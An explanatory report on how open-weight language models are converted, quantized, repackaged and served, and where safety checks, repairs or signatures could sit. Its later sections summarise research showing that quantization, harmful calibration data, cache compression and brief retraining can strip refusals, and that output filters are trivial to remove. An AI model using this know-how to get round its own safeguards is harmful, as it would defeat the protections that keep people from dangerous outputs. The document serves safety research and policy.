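# Model conversion and serving software as places for AI safety controls

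## The steps between a trained model and a running one

A large language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and instructions for using them. Training sets the weights, which determine what piece of text the model predicts will come next after any given text. To run the model, a program must load the weights, feed in text and turn the resulting predictions back into words. Companies that keep their weights private do this on machines they control. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, so other people convert the files into other formats, compress them, train them further, merge them with other models, and load them into software that the developer did not write.

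Developers usually train a chat model to decline certain requests before they release it. After that, other people control what happens to the files. Safety controls might also be possible at these later steps. For instance, a compressed copy could have to pass a test, or the person compressing the model could correct it along the way. Whether such controls are possible depends largely on what each step does to the model, which is less obvious than the word "conversion" suggests.

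Qwen4-35B-A3B, which the Qwen team at China's Alibaba released in early December 2026, is a typical case. It accepts text, images and video and answers in text. Local Model Watch's *Qwen4-35B-A3BマルチモーダルMoEモデル公開、GGUFやvLLMに対応* (2026), a Japanese release notice, reports that the main body of the model has 35 billion parameters and uses 3 to 4 billion of them to produce each token. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which models read and write.) A set of lookup tables adds about 20 billion more. One person with a question for the model might run it on a laptop with llama.cpp, a free program for running models on ordinary computers, while another might send the question to a host, a company that runs the model on its own machines and sells access.

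### The released files

The developer publishes a trained model as a folder of files rather than a program. The parameters are stored in the safetensors format. *Edge Deployment of Small Language Models* (Prieto and Abad, 2025) describes these files as holding only arrays of numbers and a light text header, so opening one cannot run hidden code. *quantize*, the guide to llama.cpp's compression tool, lists the contents of one such folder, for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B: four parameter files, plus smaller files containing a description of the architecture, the tokenizer (the table that splits text into numbered tokens), default generation settings, a licence and a use policy.

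The full-precision model is the model as its developer released it, usually with 16 bits per parameter. At 16 bits each, Qwen4's roughly 56 billion parameters take up about 112 gigabytes, more memory than most laptops have. An 8-bit version also exists, and a host with data-centre hardware would ordinarily load either version.

### Fine-tuning, distillation and merging

Either user could run Qwen4 as released, but people often alter a model for a particular purpose first. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller and more specific set of examples. It either changes the model's parameters or freezes them and adds a small set of new ones, called an adapter. Local Model Watch reports a demonstration from the Qwen4 launch that used reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to produce an adapter for sorting security alerts. On twelve tasks outside the training set, the original model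 solved four, while the model with the adapter solved six after 50 updates and three after 100. More training can make a model worse, though with so few tasks these differences may be noise.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. In its simplest form, a stronger model, the teacher, generates text, and training adjusts the student model's parameters θ to maximise the sum of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ) over that text, making each next token as probable as possible. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PsyLite Technical Report*, used distillation to build a Chinese counselling chatbot from InternLM2.5-7B-chat, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on 10,000 general examples distilled from DeepSeek's R1 model and 3,000 counselling dialogues, for which R1 generated reasoning leading from the client's question to the counsellor's reply. A second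 round of training, on examples of preferred answers, aimed to make its conversation safer. They then compressed the model to run in 5 gigabytes of memory and served it with Ollama, a program for running models locally.

When a student model is trained on text from a teacher model, only that text reaches the student. The student keeps its own architecture and parameters, so comparing the two model files number by number would not reveal the connection.

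Merging combines the parameters of two or more models by arithmetic, with little or no further training. The simplest version is a weighted average, θ = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B. If a parameter is 0.42 in one model and 0.30 in the other, an equal merge sets it to 0.36, and it averages the billions of other parameters the same way. The models must have matching architectures, which in practice they usually have because they derive from the same earlier model.

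### Converting the format

The laptop user's program needs a different file format, GGUF, which is used by llama.cpp and the programs built on it. A GGUF file holds a model's quantized parameters and is meant to include everything else needed to run them. Under the specification from ggml, the library beneath llama.cpp, the file starts with a header and a list of labelled settings, followed by a directory of the parameter arrays and then the arrays themselves. A conversion script reads the safetensors folder, renames and sometimes rearranges the arrays, and copies the tokenizer and other settings into labelled fields.

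Conversion mostly repackages the model's numbers, but they can change slightly if the script writes them in another number type. Qwen's developers train in bfloat16, a 16-bit type with a very wide range. The more common 16-bit type cannot represent the largest and smallest bfloat16 values, so Qwen's *llama.cpp*, the team's conversion guide for its earlier Qwen3 models, offers bfloat16 or 32 bits as alternatives to the usual setting.

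Conversion can also drop settings. Newer releases on Hugging Face, the best-known site for publishing models, have begun to include a field that identifies the marker around a model's reasoning, so software can separate the reasoning from the answer. GGUF conversions typically leave this field out, according to *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights*, a post by NobodyWho, which makes a library for running models locally. A model that reads images usually needs a second GGUF file. The ggml specification warns that ggml's built-in handling of tokens may be less accurate than the original tokenizer.

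The same specification has fields for the name of whoever quantized the model, the address of the source, and the number and names of its parent models, such as those combined in a merge. All are optional, and the person converting the file fills them in.

ONNX, another format, stores a graph of the operations to perform along with the weights. GGUF has no such graph, so a program that runs a GGUF file must already contain code for the model's architecture. The host can skip conversion by using vLLM or SGLang, two engines common in data centres that load safetensors files directly.

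### Quantization: rounding in blocks

Even in the right format, the model is too big for the laptop. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory and runs faster. In llama.cpp's tests, converting Llama 3.1 8B from a 16-bit file to Q4_K_M, a popular preset that averages 4.9 bits per weight, cut its size from 14.96 to 4.58 gibibytes and sped up text generation from 29 to 72 tokens a second. If Qwen4 also averaged 4.9 bits per weight, it would shrink from 112 gigabytes to about 34.

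*Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) describes the arithmetic. The tool divides each array into blocks, typically of 32 weights. It stores one shared scale, s, for each block and a small whole number, the code q, for each weight. In the simplest 4-bit scheme, q is the weight divided by s, rounded to the nearest whole number and clipped to the range −8 to 7, the sixteen values that four bits can represent. The restored weight is s × q.

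In an example with invented values, six weights come from one block, and the largest in absolute value is −0.80. A scale of 0.80 ÷ 8 = 0.10 lets the lowest code, −8, represent that weight exactly.

| Original weight | Divided by 0.10 | Code | Restored weight | Error (original − restored) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −0.80 | −8.0 | −8 | −0.80 | 0.00 |
| 0.42 | 4.2 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 0.38 | 3.8 | 4 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
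| −0.13 | −1.3 | −1 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| 0.07 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.03 |
| 0.26 | 2.6 | 3 | 0.30 | −0.04 |

The file keeps only the scale and the codes. Thirty-two 4-bit codes and a 16-bit scale take 144 bits (4.5 per weight), compared with 512 bits (16 per weight) for the original weights.

The weights 0.42 and 0.38 get the same code, as would any other weight between 0.35 and 0.45, so someone with only the quantized file can't tell what the original value was. Two different full-precision models can also have identical quantized parameters, if each block gets the same scale in both models and each weight falls in the same rounding interval. Weights that are almost equal can get different codes if they are on opposite sides of an interval's edge. For example, 0.449 and 0.451 get codes 4 and 5 and come back as 0.40 and 0.50.

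Unless a weight is clipped, its error is at most half the scale. Kurt models the error as spread evenly across that range, which gives a variance of s²/12, where s is the scale. One extra bit per weight roughly halves the scale, which cuts the variance to about a quarter. Small blocks reduce error because an unusually large weight then increases the scale only for the other weights in its block. The newer "K-quant" presets, such as Q4_K_M, group 256 weights into a super-block, divide that into smaller blocks, and compress the scales as well. They also keep some arrays at higher precision than others.

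The steps so far use only the weights. Calibration data adds information about how the model uses them. It is sample text run through the model to decide which weights must be rounded most carefully. llama.cpp has a tool that runs this text and sums the squares of the activations, the intermediate numbers that the weights multiply. The resulting "importance matrix" gives high scores to weights that multiply large activations. The quantizer then searches for the scale that minimizes each block's total error. Errors in weights with higher importance scores count for more in that total (Liu and Tsai, 2026, *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*).

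In the example above, the squared errors at a scale of 0.10 add up to 0.0042. A scale of 0.11 does worse, at 0.0074. Now suppose the calibration text makes the weight −0.13 so important that its squared error counts twenty times. The totals become 0.0213 at 0.10 and 0.0150 at 0.11, and the search prefers 0.11. At that scale 0.42 gets code 4 and 0.38 gets code 3. The original model is the same as before, and a different sample of text has produced a different file. (AWQ, another method, also uses example data, but Qwen describes it as rescaling the important weights beforehand so that they survive the rounding.)

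A quantized file depends on more than the original weights. Liu and Tsai list the recipe, calibration input, tokenizer, template and metadata, as well as the compiler and processor, because tiny differences in arithmetic can lead the search to choose a different scale. llama.cpp's quantizer also has options to overwrite settings and delete whole layers, so a step called quantization can include changes unrelated to rounding.

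Some developers quantize their own models. Google publishes 4-bit GGUF files for its open-weight Gemma 4 family, produced with a training process that accounts for quantization. It also supplies half-precision weights for people who want to convert to other formats.

### From the hub into memory

The finished file goes onto a model hub, a site where people publish and download models. Hugging Face has more than 3 million public models, and developers have built over 170,000 models on Qwen, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of the company's autumn report. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an account of the report's summer edition, says that most American open models above 100 billion parameters in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tunes, quantizations, format conversions or hardware adaptations of Chinese ones.

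A repackager is a person or firm that publishes converted or quantized copies of models made by others. ggml-org, the group behind llama.cpp, does this for Qwen4. Uploading a copy adds a name, a description and a download address but doesn't change the parameters.

One command then makes llama.cpp, an inference engine that loads a model and produces its answers, fetch the GGUF file and start. It does not rebuild the 16-bit model first. Kurt describes routines that work directly on the packed codes, while Qwen describes the engine as restoring the weights for computation. Both can be true, because a routine can restore a block of weights, use it and discard it. Activations mostly stay at higher precision, though some routines briefly round those too, and the stored parameters do not change.

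On the other route, the host loads the 16-bit or 8-bit files into vLLM or SGLang and serves many customers at once. The host chooses the precision, engine and settings, and the customer receives only answers. Google's *Gemma 4* announcement promotes both routes, with weights to download and Google's own cloud for larger workloads.

### The chat template and the answer

A model only continues text, so a conversation has to become a single stretch of text before the model can process it. A script stored with the model, called the chat template, produces the exact text the model reads. It puts markers around each turn to show whose turn it is, adds descriptions of any tools the model may call, and opens a turn for the reply. It can also insert standing instructions that the user never sees. NobodyWho puts Gemma 4's template at about 250 lines of Jinja, a language with loops and conditions, and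 names several separate programs that interpret such scripts in different engines.

The template doesn't change any of the model's parameters, but it determines what the model receives. For Qwen4, the developer supplies reference code for this step and keeps a Jinja template for compatibility with older software. Local Model Watch notes that the template may produce different token numbers from the reference code. The model could therefore process slightly different input when the laptop user and the host's customer type the same question.

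The engine runs the tokens through the parameters to get a probability for every possible next token, then chooses one according to its sampling settings. The recommended settings for Qwen4's reasoning mode restrict the choice to the 20 most likely tokens, then to the smallest group of those that covers 95 per cent of the probability. With reasoning off, the figure is 80 per cent and a penalty discourages repetition. A recent addition to GGUF lets the file store such settings, including the order in which to apply them. The engine appends the chosen token and repeats the process until the model produces an end marker. A host, or a laptop user with enough spare memory, can add a guard model, which is a separate model that screens requests before this loop or answers after it.

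### Checks and repairs

A safety control at any of these steps could be a check or a repair. A check tests what enters or leaves the step and passes or fails it, without changing the model. Someone quantizing Qwen4 might run the same few hundred prompts through the full-precision and 4-bit versions, and withhold the 4-bit version if it complied with more harmful requests. A hub might compare an uploaded chat template with the developer's, or an engine might reject a file that lacks a valid signature.

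A repair alters the model or its settings to change its behaviour. The person quantizing the model might add harmful requests and refusals to the calibration data, hoping to reduce the rounding error in the weights most active in refusing, or might train the compressed model a little further. A faulty template is repaired by restoring the original.

A check needs a criterion for failure and someone with the authority to act on the result, since it does not improve the model by itself. A repair produces a new model that differs from the output of an ordinary conversion and needs its own check. A repair also complicates re-derivation, which means repeating a conversion from its stated inputs to see whether it produces a bit-for-bit identical file. Anyone attempting this must know about the repair and repeat it too.

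Repairs are more limited after quantization than before it, because the laptop file no longer contains the exact weights. Someone with only that file can train it further or replace it, but cannot tell whether a restored 0.40 was originally 0.42 or 0.38.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Trained parameters | safetensors files, tokenizer, settings | Packaging |
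| Fine-tuning | Model, new examples | Altered model or adapter | Parameters |
| Distillation | Teacher's outputs, student model | Retrained student | Student's parameters |
| Merging | Two or more matching models | One model | Parameters |
| Format conversion | safetensors folder | GGUF or ONNX file | Packaging; sometimes settings; parameters slightly, if the number type changes |
| Quantization | Model, recipe, optional calibration data | Smaller file | Parameters; settings if the operator chooses |
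| Publication | Finished file | Download page on a hub | Packaging |
| Loading | Downloaded file | Model in memory | Settings |
| Chat template | Conversation | Text for the model | Input only |
| Answer | Tokens, sampling settings | Reply | Nothing in the model |

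## Who controls each step

Open-weight licences generally let people copy and alter the files, so the parties that handle Qwen4 between its release and its use seldom need one another's permission. A host's customers deal only with the host, which makes most of the later decisions alone.

In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) sort the parties to an AI system into six roles: infrastructure providers, data providers, model providers, intermediaries, public-facing firms and users. One company can have several roles. They describe intermediaries as typically having no direct contact with end users. Repackagers don't fit that description well, because a laptop user downloads the model file directly from them.

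| Party | Can change alone | Cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Released weights, original chat template, licence, official formats | Copies that other people already have |
| Repackager | Compression recipe, calibration data, template, settings, file name | The developer's own files |
| Model hub | Which files it hosts, how it ranks and labels them | Files on users' disks or on other sites |
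| Engine maintainers | Which architectures the program can run, its default settings | Other people's modified copies of the program |
| Chip maker | Its drivers, and the code it offers for its own chips | Whether the maintainers accept that code |
| Host | Precision, engine, hidden instructions, guard model | What other hosts do |
| Local user | Anything on the user's own machine | What a host runs |

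Corrections reach users slowly. If the Qwen team fixes a faulty chat template on its own page, a GGUF file made the week before still contains the old one. Each repackager has to notice the fix and publish a new file, and each user has to download that file or override the template by hand.

### Repackagers

Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories (each is one model's page and files) on Hugging Face in August 2026. The 198 that contained model weights came from 61 publishers. The party that quantizes a model usually did not train it.

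Popular models tend to have several repackagers. *EvoCache* (Wang and Buyya, 2027) grouped the 1,000 most-downloaded GGUF repositories by the source model each one listed. At least two independent publishers offered 61 of the 100 most popular models, with a median of three publishers. Those 61 models accounted for about three quarters of the downloads.

A comparison of files covered 738 cases in which different publishers offered the same model with the same quantization setting. In 724 of them (98.1 per cent), no two publishers had a file in common.

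Files from different publishers can differ only slightly. Wang and Buyya compared 42 pairs of files in detail, all from small models. In 19 pairs, at least 90 per cent of the one-mebibyte chunks were identical. In the other 23, at most 41.8 per cent were, because the publishers had used different calibration text or only one of them had calibrated. Even in those pairs, a median of 81 per cent of the bytes matched once the parameter arrays were aligned. A mismatch between two publishers' files is therefore very weak evidence about whether either file is sound.

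Files labelled with the same preset can contain different number types. Liu and Tsai studied three small Qwen3.5 models from bartowski, a prolific repackager, whose download pages described the files only as Q4_K_M. In each model, 75 to 100 arrays had a different number type from the one llama.cpp's standard Q4_K_M preset assigns. Bartowski had kept some arrays at 32 bits and given others more bits than usual. These changes probably help users, but users would have to inspect the file to discover them. Only 19 of the 198 download pages gave the version of llama.cpp that made the file.

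A repackager's choice can also decide whether a model works at all. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) tested 305 files from the official library of Ollama, which has its own registry of converted models. From 15 model lines, the test covered every build of 8 gigabytes or less that could write code and had a stated precision. Seven files each solved at most six of 164 programming problems, although higher-precision files of the same models did far better. Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights, without calibration data, and got exactly the same parameters each time. This showed that the files weren't corrupt and that somebody had published them after using the simplest conversion method. Neither the library's pages nor the files recorded a test of whether they worked.

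For one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, adding calibration raised the score from zero to between 76 and 113 problems at three of the four compression levels where it had failed. The same uncalibrated recipe worked on the smaller 1.5-billion-parameter version, so nobody could have predicted the failures from the recipe alone.

### How much of the traffic goes to derived models

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, used the company's internal download logs from June 2020 to August 2025 for *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). In the final year, three organisations that mainly repackage other people's work received over 22 per cent of downloads of models less than a year old. The largest, lmstudio-community, had 16.4 per cent, compared with 9.6 per cent for DeepSeek and 4.6 per cent for Qwen. Another of the three, comfy, mostly handles image and video models.

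Longpre and colleagues also traced how a sample of the most-downloaded models over the whole five years had been derived. Fine-tuned models received 21 per cent of the downloads, models with further general training 16 per cent, and quantized models 4 per cent. Together, the three received about 41 per cent if no model is counted twice. Models altered in two or more rounds received 7 per cent.

The figure for quantized models (4 per cent) is much lower than the figure for repackagers (22 per cent), partly because the sample goes back to 2020, when hardly anyone downloaded quantized models. Their share was 3.8 per cent in 2024 and 12.2 per cent in 2025. Another reason is that repackagers also publish files that they have converted but not compressed.

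Some models are downloaded more often as third-party conversions than as the original files. *Darwin Family* (2026), which describes a set of merged models, reports about 33,000 downloads of the official files by April 2026 and about 63,600 of GGUF and other third-party versions, or roughly two thirds of the total.

All these counts depend on labels that uploaders fill in. *modelDNA* (2026), which presents a tool for tracing a model's ancestry, notes that the field for a parent model is optional and that nobody verifies it. It cites an earlier measurement in which more than 60 per cent of models on Hugging Face named no parent. Published counts of derived models probably miss many, including some whose makers deliberately removed the safeguards.

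The supply of original models is much more concentrated. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and counted 942 million downloads for Qwen by March 2026, nearly twice as many as for Meta's Llama. In February 2026, 69 per cent of new fine-tunes and adaptations started from a Qwen model. This count leaves out GGUF copies, so it describes people who train models further. A weakness in Qwen's refusal training could therefore appear in thousands of models with other names.

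### The people who write llama.cpp

llama.cpp can run a new model architecture only after someone writes code for it. In *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, Lee, Li and Widder (2026) investigated who does this work. They collected 7,681 merged pull requests (proposed changes that the maintainers accepted) from March 2023 to March 2026 and sorted them, mainly by which files they changed, into categories such as model support, conversion tools and code for particular chips.

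To identify each author's employer, Lee and colleagues first checked whether the author belonged to ggml-org, then checked the author's email address, and then the employer named on the author's profile. They marked the rest as unknown. They also read company announcements, contributors' blogs and project discussions to work out why firms took part.

Individual contributors wrote about 65 per cent of the merged changes in the project's first months and about 30 per cent by 2026, as the share from companies and the core team grew. The number of individual contributors may not have fallen, because these figures measure only their share of the changes.

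The companies that train the models do little of this work. Among the 69 model families with at least five merged changes, the models' owners wrote 6.7 per cent of the changes, and the median owner wrote none. The core team wrote 34.4 per cent, and people of unknown affiliation wrote 30.2 per cent. Only seven companies contributed to model support, including Google, IBM, Microsoft and Tencent.

The owners' true share could be higher, since some contributors of unknown affiliation may work for model developers. But even if a third of the unknown contributions came from owners' staff, the owners' share would still be below one in five. The count also gives a one-line correction the same weight as a new architecture. Even so, it seems clear that most developers leave it to others to make their models run in llama.cpp. A developer who tests a model's refusals before release usually uses different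 code from what the laptop user will run.

Chip makers are more active. By March 2026 llama.cpp had 17 backends, which are sections of code for particular kinds of processor. The median backend had received 40 merged changes, compared with five for the median model family. Nvidia's CUDA backend had the most, roughly 800, but Nvidia's engineers wrote only a minority of them. The most prolific contributor to it was a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, working in a private capacity. AMD and the Chinese firm Moore Threads mostly added thin layers of code that let their chips use the CUDA code.

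Nvidia has put more effort into Vulkan, a backend meant to work on any maker's chips, and by 2026 Nvidia engineers were writing about half of its changes. One change added support for a feature that exists only on Nvidia hardware. These changes don't alter a model's stored parameters or its template. A chip maker's influence over safety is indirect. It can make one compression format run faster than another, which gives people a reason to choose the faster one.

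### Hugging Face

Georgi Gerganov, who started llama.cpp, founded the company ggml.ai in June 2023 with backing from the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. In February 2026 ggml.ai joined Hugging Face, and Gerganov and the core team became full-time employees there. The code kept its MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute it.

The two organisations had been working together for some time. According to Lee and colleagues, Hugging Face had already contributed llama.cpp's script for converting models from the hub into GGUF and its feature for downloading models directly from the hub. Hugging Face now hosts most of the relevant files, has shaped the main tool for converting them, and employs the main developers of the program that loads them. Lee and colleagues describe it as approaching an "obligatory passage point", a sociologist's term for a place everyone has to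 go through.

Hugging Face controls the defaults: where people start searching for a model, which script the instructions recommend, and what the standard command does. People can work around these defaults, because a GGUF file works the same wherever it came from. Ollama depends on llama.cpp to run models but distributes them through its own library, and one internet-wide scan that Patodiya cites found 155,423 publicly reachable copies of Ollama. If Hugging Face added a check that people disliked, they could continue from the last version without it. Most people never change a default, though, so the company still has considerable power, and whether any company should have it is partly a political question.

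No single firm dominates Hugging Face. Google, Amazon, Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Qualcomm, IBM and Salesforce all took part in its $235 million funding round in 2023. The company reportedly turned down a further $500 million from Nvidia to avoid giving one investor too much influence.

### The data-centre engines

The engines that hosts use have different owners. vLLM began in 2023 at a laboratory of the University of California, Berkeley, and the PyTorch Foundation, a non-profit, has hosted the project since 2025. In January 2026 its creators and core maintainers launched a company, Inferact, to commercialise it. SiliconANGLE's *Inferact launches with $150M in funding to commercialize vLLM* (2026) reports that the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Lightspeed led the investment, which valued Inferact at $800 million. The founders include Ion Stoica, who directs the Berkeley laboratory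 and co-founded the data company Databricks. Cooley, the law firm that advised on the deal, also lists Sequoia Capital, Databricks' investment arm and a Berkeley university fund among the backers in *Inferact Announces $150 Million Seed Financing* (2026).

SGLang followed the same path four months later. Its creators and core maintainers founded RadixArk, which raised $100 million at a valuation of $400 million. Accel led the round with Spark Capital. The other investors included Nvidia's venture fund, AMD, Databricks and the chief executive of the chip maker Broadcom, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, AMD back $100M round for AI tooling startup RadixArk* (2026). RadixArk says that Google, Microsoft, Oracle, LinkedIn and xAI use SGLang. The third large engine, TensorRT-LLM, is Nvidia's own and runs on its chips.

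The core developers of the main local engine work for a company that distributes models, while those of the two independent data-centre engines work for start-ups that need to earn money from firms running models at scale. A model hub might want a safety check because its reputation depends on the files it hosts. A start-up like Inferact would more likely add one if paying customers asked for it. Nvidia has a stake in both distribution and serving, since it has invested in Hugging Face and RadixArk and owns TensorRT-LLM.

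vLLM and SGLang are open source, like llama.cpp, so a host can modify its own copy without telling anyone. The customer has no direct way to see which engine, precision or hidden instructions produced an answer.

### Few hands and many

Few people write the software. One core team reviews changes to llama.cpp, which Ollama and LM Studio, two popular programs for running models at home, both rely on. Three engines are the most prominent in data centres. Hosting is about as concentrated, with Hugging Face far ahead for open models. The release of original models is too, since most new adaptations start from Qwen.

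Many people fine-tune, merge and quantize models, and many publish them, because anyone with an account can upload a file. A check adopted by lmstudio-community and bartowski alone would cover a large share of the quantized files that people download, though nobody could oblige other publishers to adopt it. Control is most dispersed when models run locally, because each user controls their own machine, whereas a hosting service decides for all of its customers.

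Most people who convert and quantize models into GGUF files use llama.cpp's tools or closely related ones, and choose their own recipe, calibration text and settings. A warning built into llama.cpp's quantizer would reach most repackagers with their next update, but any of them could delete it from their own copy.

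## Four views on where safety controls belong

Conversion software such as llama.cpp's quantizer could include a small safety control, such as a warning. It could also go further and test, repair or sign each new file, or it could do none of this and leave safety to other people. Researchers and engineers disagree about which would be best, though they seldom argue with one another. Some study compression, while others study the security of downloads, the misuse of open-weight models, or companies' power over shared software. They start from different ideas of what is likely to go wrong.

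### Test and repair the model during conversion

Developers usually test the full-precision model, but the laptop user runs a compressed copy. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), a survey of methods that reshape a model's parameters before rounding them, warns that safety results for the original do not automatically carry over to a low-bit copy. If the copy is less safe, the laptop may have no other safeguard. According to *MOMAT* (2026), which proposes a defence for compressed models on small devices, such models typically run without a guard model or monitoring by a server.

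People who compress models often check answer quality first and test safety later, if at all. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined whether a good quality score can stand in for a safety test by comparing 45 compressed versions of six small models with their baselines. In nine versions, refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 percentage points while the quality score fell by no more than 2. The worst was a 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B, which would have passed a quality check because its quality score rose by 8 points, even though its refusals fell by 68.

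Seven of the nine came from AWQ and GPTQ, two 4-bit methods outside the GGUF family. The other two were GGUF files at 2 and 3 bits. Users of 4-bit GGUF files therefore have less reason to worry than the overall count suggests, though Kadadekar still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M files. The modest conclusion is that a model with good quality still needs a safety test.

Other researchers want the conversion software to fix the problem as well as look for it. In *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) call the usual aim of quantization "fundamentally incomplete". Quantization software tries to keep the compressed model's outputs close to the original's on average. Safety training changes only a small part of those outputs, so a copy can score well on average and still lose its refusals. Wee, Kim and colleagues add a second aim to the calculation,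 which is to keep the copy close to the safety-trained model and move it away from the version from before that training. The method used ordinary calibration data and no special collection of harmful prompts. On a model with 7 billion parameters, it lengthened a 22-minute job to about 26 minutes.

Quantization also comes at a convenient point for repairing a model's safety. Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, call it an "almost inevitable" step in deploying a model, so a repair made there needs no extra stage. Their main aim is to undo damage from earlier fine-tuning, which otherwise tends to require retraining. Their method took less than 40 minutes on a single gaming graphics card for a 7-billion-parameter model. Quantization is usually the last step that changes the parameters, so later steps are unlikely to overwrite the repair.

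Supporters of repair differ on the details. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) corrects the model after quantization by changing only the weights that matter most to safety. Wee and colleagues object that this needs extra curated data and does not address the cause. Chen and colleagues also want closer scrutiny of the sample data that some quantization methods use. With one 4-bit method that fine-tunes as it compresses, the attack success rate for Llama 2 was 18.5 per cent when the samples were harmless and 77.4 per cent when they were openly harmful.

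*Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) recommends that designers of compression methods give fairness and robustness the same weight as accuracy. It also suggests that developers train models whose safe behaviour survives compression, which would return part of the responsibility for safety to them.

Testing the file would still miss some problems that the inference engine introduces. Engines can compress the KV cache, the temporary memory that holds a conversation while the model is answering. Xu (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, found that this setting reduced one 7-billion-parameter model's refusals by 15.2 per cent, while perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3 per cent. The argument for testing compressed files therefore probably applies to engine settings too.

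The case for changing the tools depends on whether ordinary quantization damages refusals often enough to matter at the precisions people use, and whether repairs work on the files that repackagers publish. Wee and colleagues tested models of up to 13 billion parameters with both weights and activations at 4 bits. They left for future work weight-only quantization, which is closer to what most GGUF users have. Their method also needs the model from before safety training, which developers often but don't always publish.

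Above all, the person converting the model has to want the repair. Tan and colleagues have in mind a company that fine-tunes a model, sells access to it and remains responsible for harmful answers, which gives it a reason to spend 40 minutes on a repair. A hobbyist uploading a free file has less reason, and someone who wants a model without refusals has none.

### Prove what the file is

Security engineers worry instead that the file a user loads may not be the one the user thinks it is. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) points out in its case for signing that the team that trains a model is usually not the team that deploys it. A digital signature lets anyone check who signed a file and whether it has changed since.

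In April 2025, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues at Google, Nvidia and the security firm HiddenLayer announced software for signing and checking models of any format and size (*Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). Google (2025) says the software is meant to let users verify that an application is using exactly the model its developer created. The software's documentation, *model-signing 1.1.1*, says users should be able to check claims about a model themselves instead of simply trusting whoever trained it. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, backs the same approach in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), which aims for tamper-proof records of how a model was made.

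None of this requires deciding what a model should refuse, which is an advantage for a program that strangers use for all sorts of purposes. A signature either matches or it doesn't, whereas a refusal test needs someone to choose the prompts and judge the replies. Kadadekar had two AI models judge 11,470 replies, and their verdicts differed on about one in ten, though the differences did not change which compressed versions counted as dangerous.

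Conversion breaks the chain, however, because once a repackager quantizes Qwen4, the new file no longer matches anything the Qwen team signed. The repackager can sign the new file, but as Liu and Tsai point out, this proves only who published it. A dishonest repackager can also sign a file that is not a faithful copy of the original.

Liu and Tsai propose that repackagers publish a signed list of everything that went into the conversion, so that anyone could repeat it and compare the results. The proposal is modelled on the "reproducible builds" movement in ordinary software, whose members rebuild programs from source code to check the published versions. After about a decade of work, more than 96 per cent of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux, came out identical in continuous rebuild tests. Similar work on AI models has hardly begun, and none of the 198 GGUF repositories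 that Liu and Tsai examined recorded enough information for a full check.

Re-derivation is useful only if honest conversions of the same inputs produce the same file, repackagers disclose those inputs, and someone does the checking. Liu and Tsai state explicitly that the original model must also be sound, or have been judged sound by someone else. If the developer's weights contain something harmful, a faithful conversion reproduces it and passes. A conversion that uses bad calibration data also passes if the repackager declares the data. The five faulty Ollama files whose parameters Patodiya reproduced show that this can happen without bad intent.

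Supporters of signing don't generally oppose behavioural tests, but they focus on the narrower problem of altered files. A behavioural test can easily miss an alteration, since the altered file may behave normally on every prompt in the test.

### Put the controls where users cannot remove them

Signatures and repairs do little to stop a person who wants a dangerous model and controls the computer it runs on. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) treats such people as a central concern. Its 22 authors come from universities, safety organisations, Hugging Face, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. They accept that filters can be very valuable additions to an open-weight release, but call them "trivial" for users to disable.

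One view focuses on safeguards that are particularly important for open-weight models and that users cannot easily switch off. Filters on harmful outputs do not meet these criteria. Safeguards that do include removing dangerous material from the training data, training models to resist later tampering, testing deliberately altered versions before release, releasing models in stages, and tracing them after release. The developer is responsible for most of this work.

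One view is that safety controls should start with the training data, because a model can't easily provide information that was filtered out before training. Casper and colleagues cite one project in which filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model. Safeguards that developers add after training are much weaker. Further training usually undoes them within dozens of steps, and even the best have lasted only several hundred steps in outside tests.

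(The word "tamper" causes some confusion here. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* says that signatures make models "tamper resistant", meaning that users can detect a change to the file. In the work on open-weight risk, a tamper-resistant model is one that stays safe even after somebody tries to retrain it.)

A repair made during quantization differs somewhat from the safeguards that Casper and colleagues call trivial to disable, because it is part of the model's parameters and there is no separate filter to switch off. But a user can avoid it by downloading the original model and converting it with an unmodified tool, or can train it away, so it offers little more protection against a determined person.

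Casper and colleagues report that data filtering seems to build durable safeguards when it removes whole areas of science from the training data, but not when it targets simpler tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests. Most quantization repairs try to protect those refusals, whereas filtering works by limiting what a model knows, so the two methods are poor substitutes for each other.

Filtering has also had uneven results. One attempt with gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, was ineffective, and a model that knows nothing about biological threats can still answer questions about them if the user supplies a relevant textbook. Even if a model resists thousands of steps of retraining, an attacker may need only minutes and tens of dollars to overcome that resistance.

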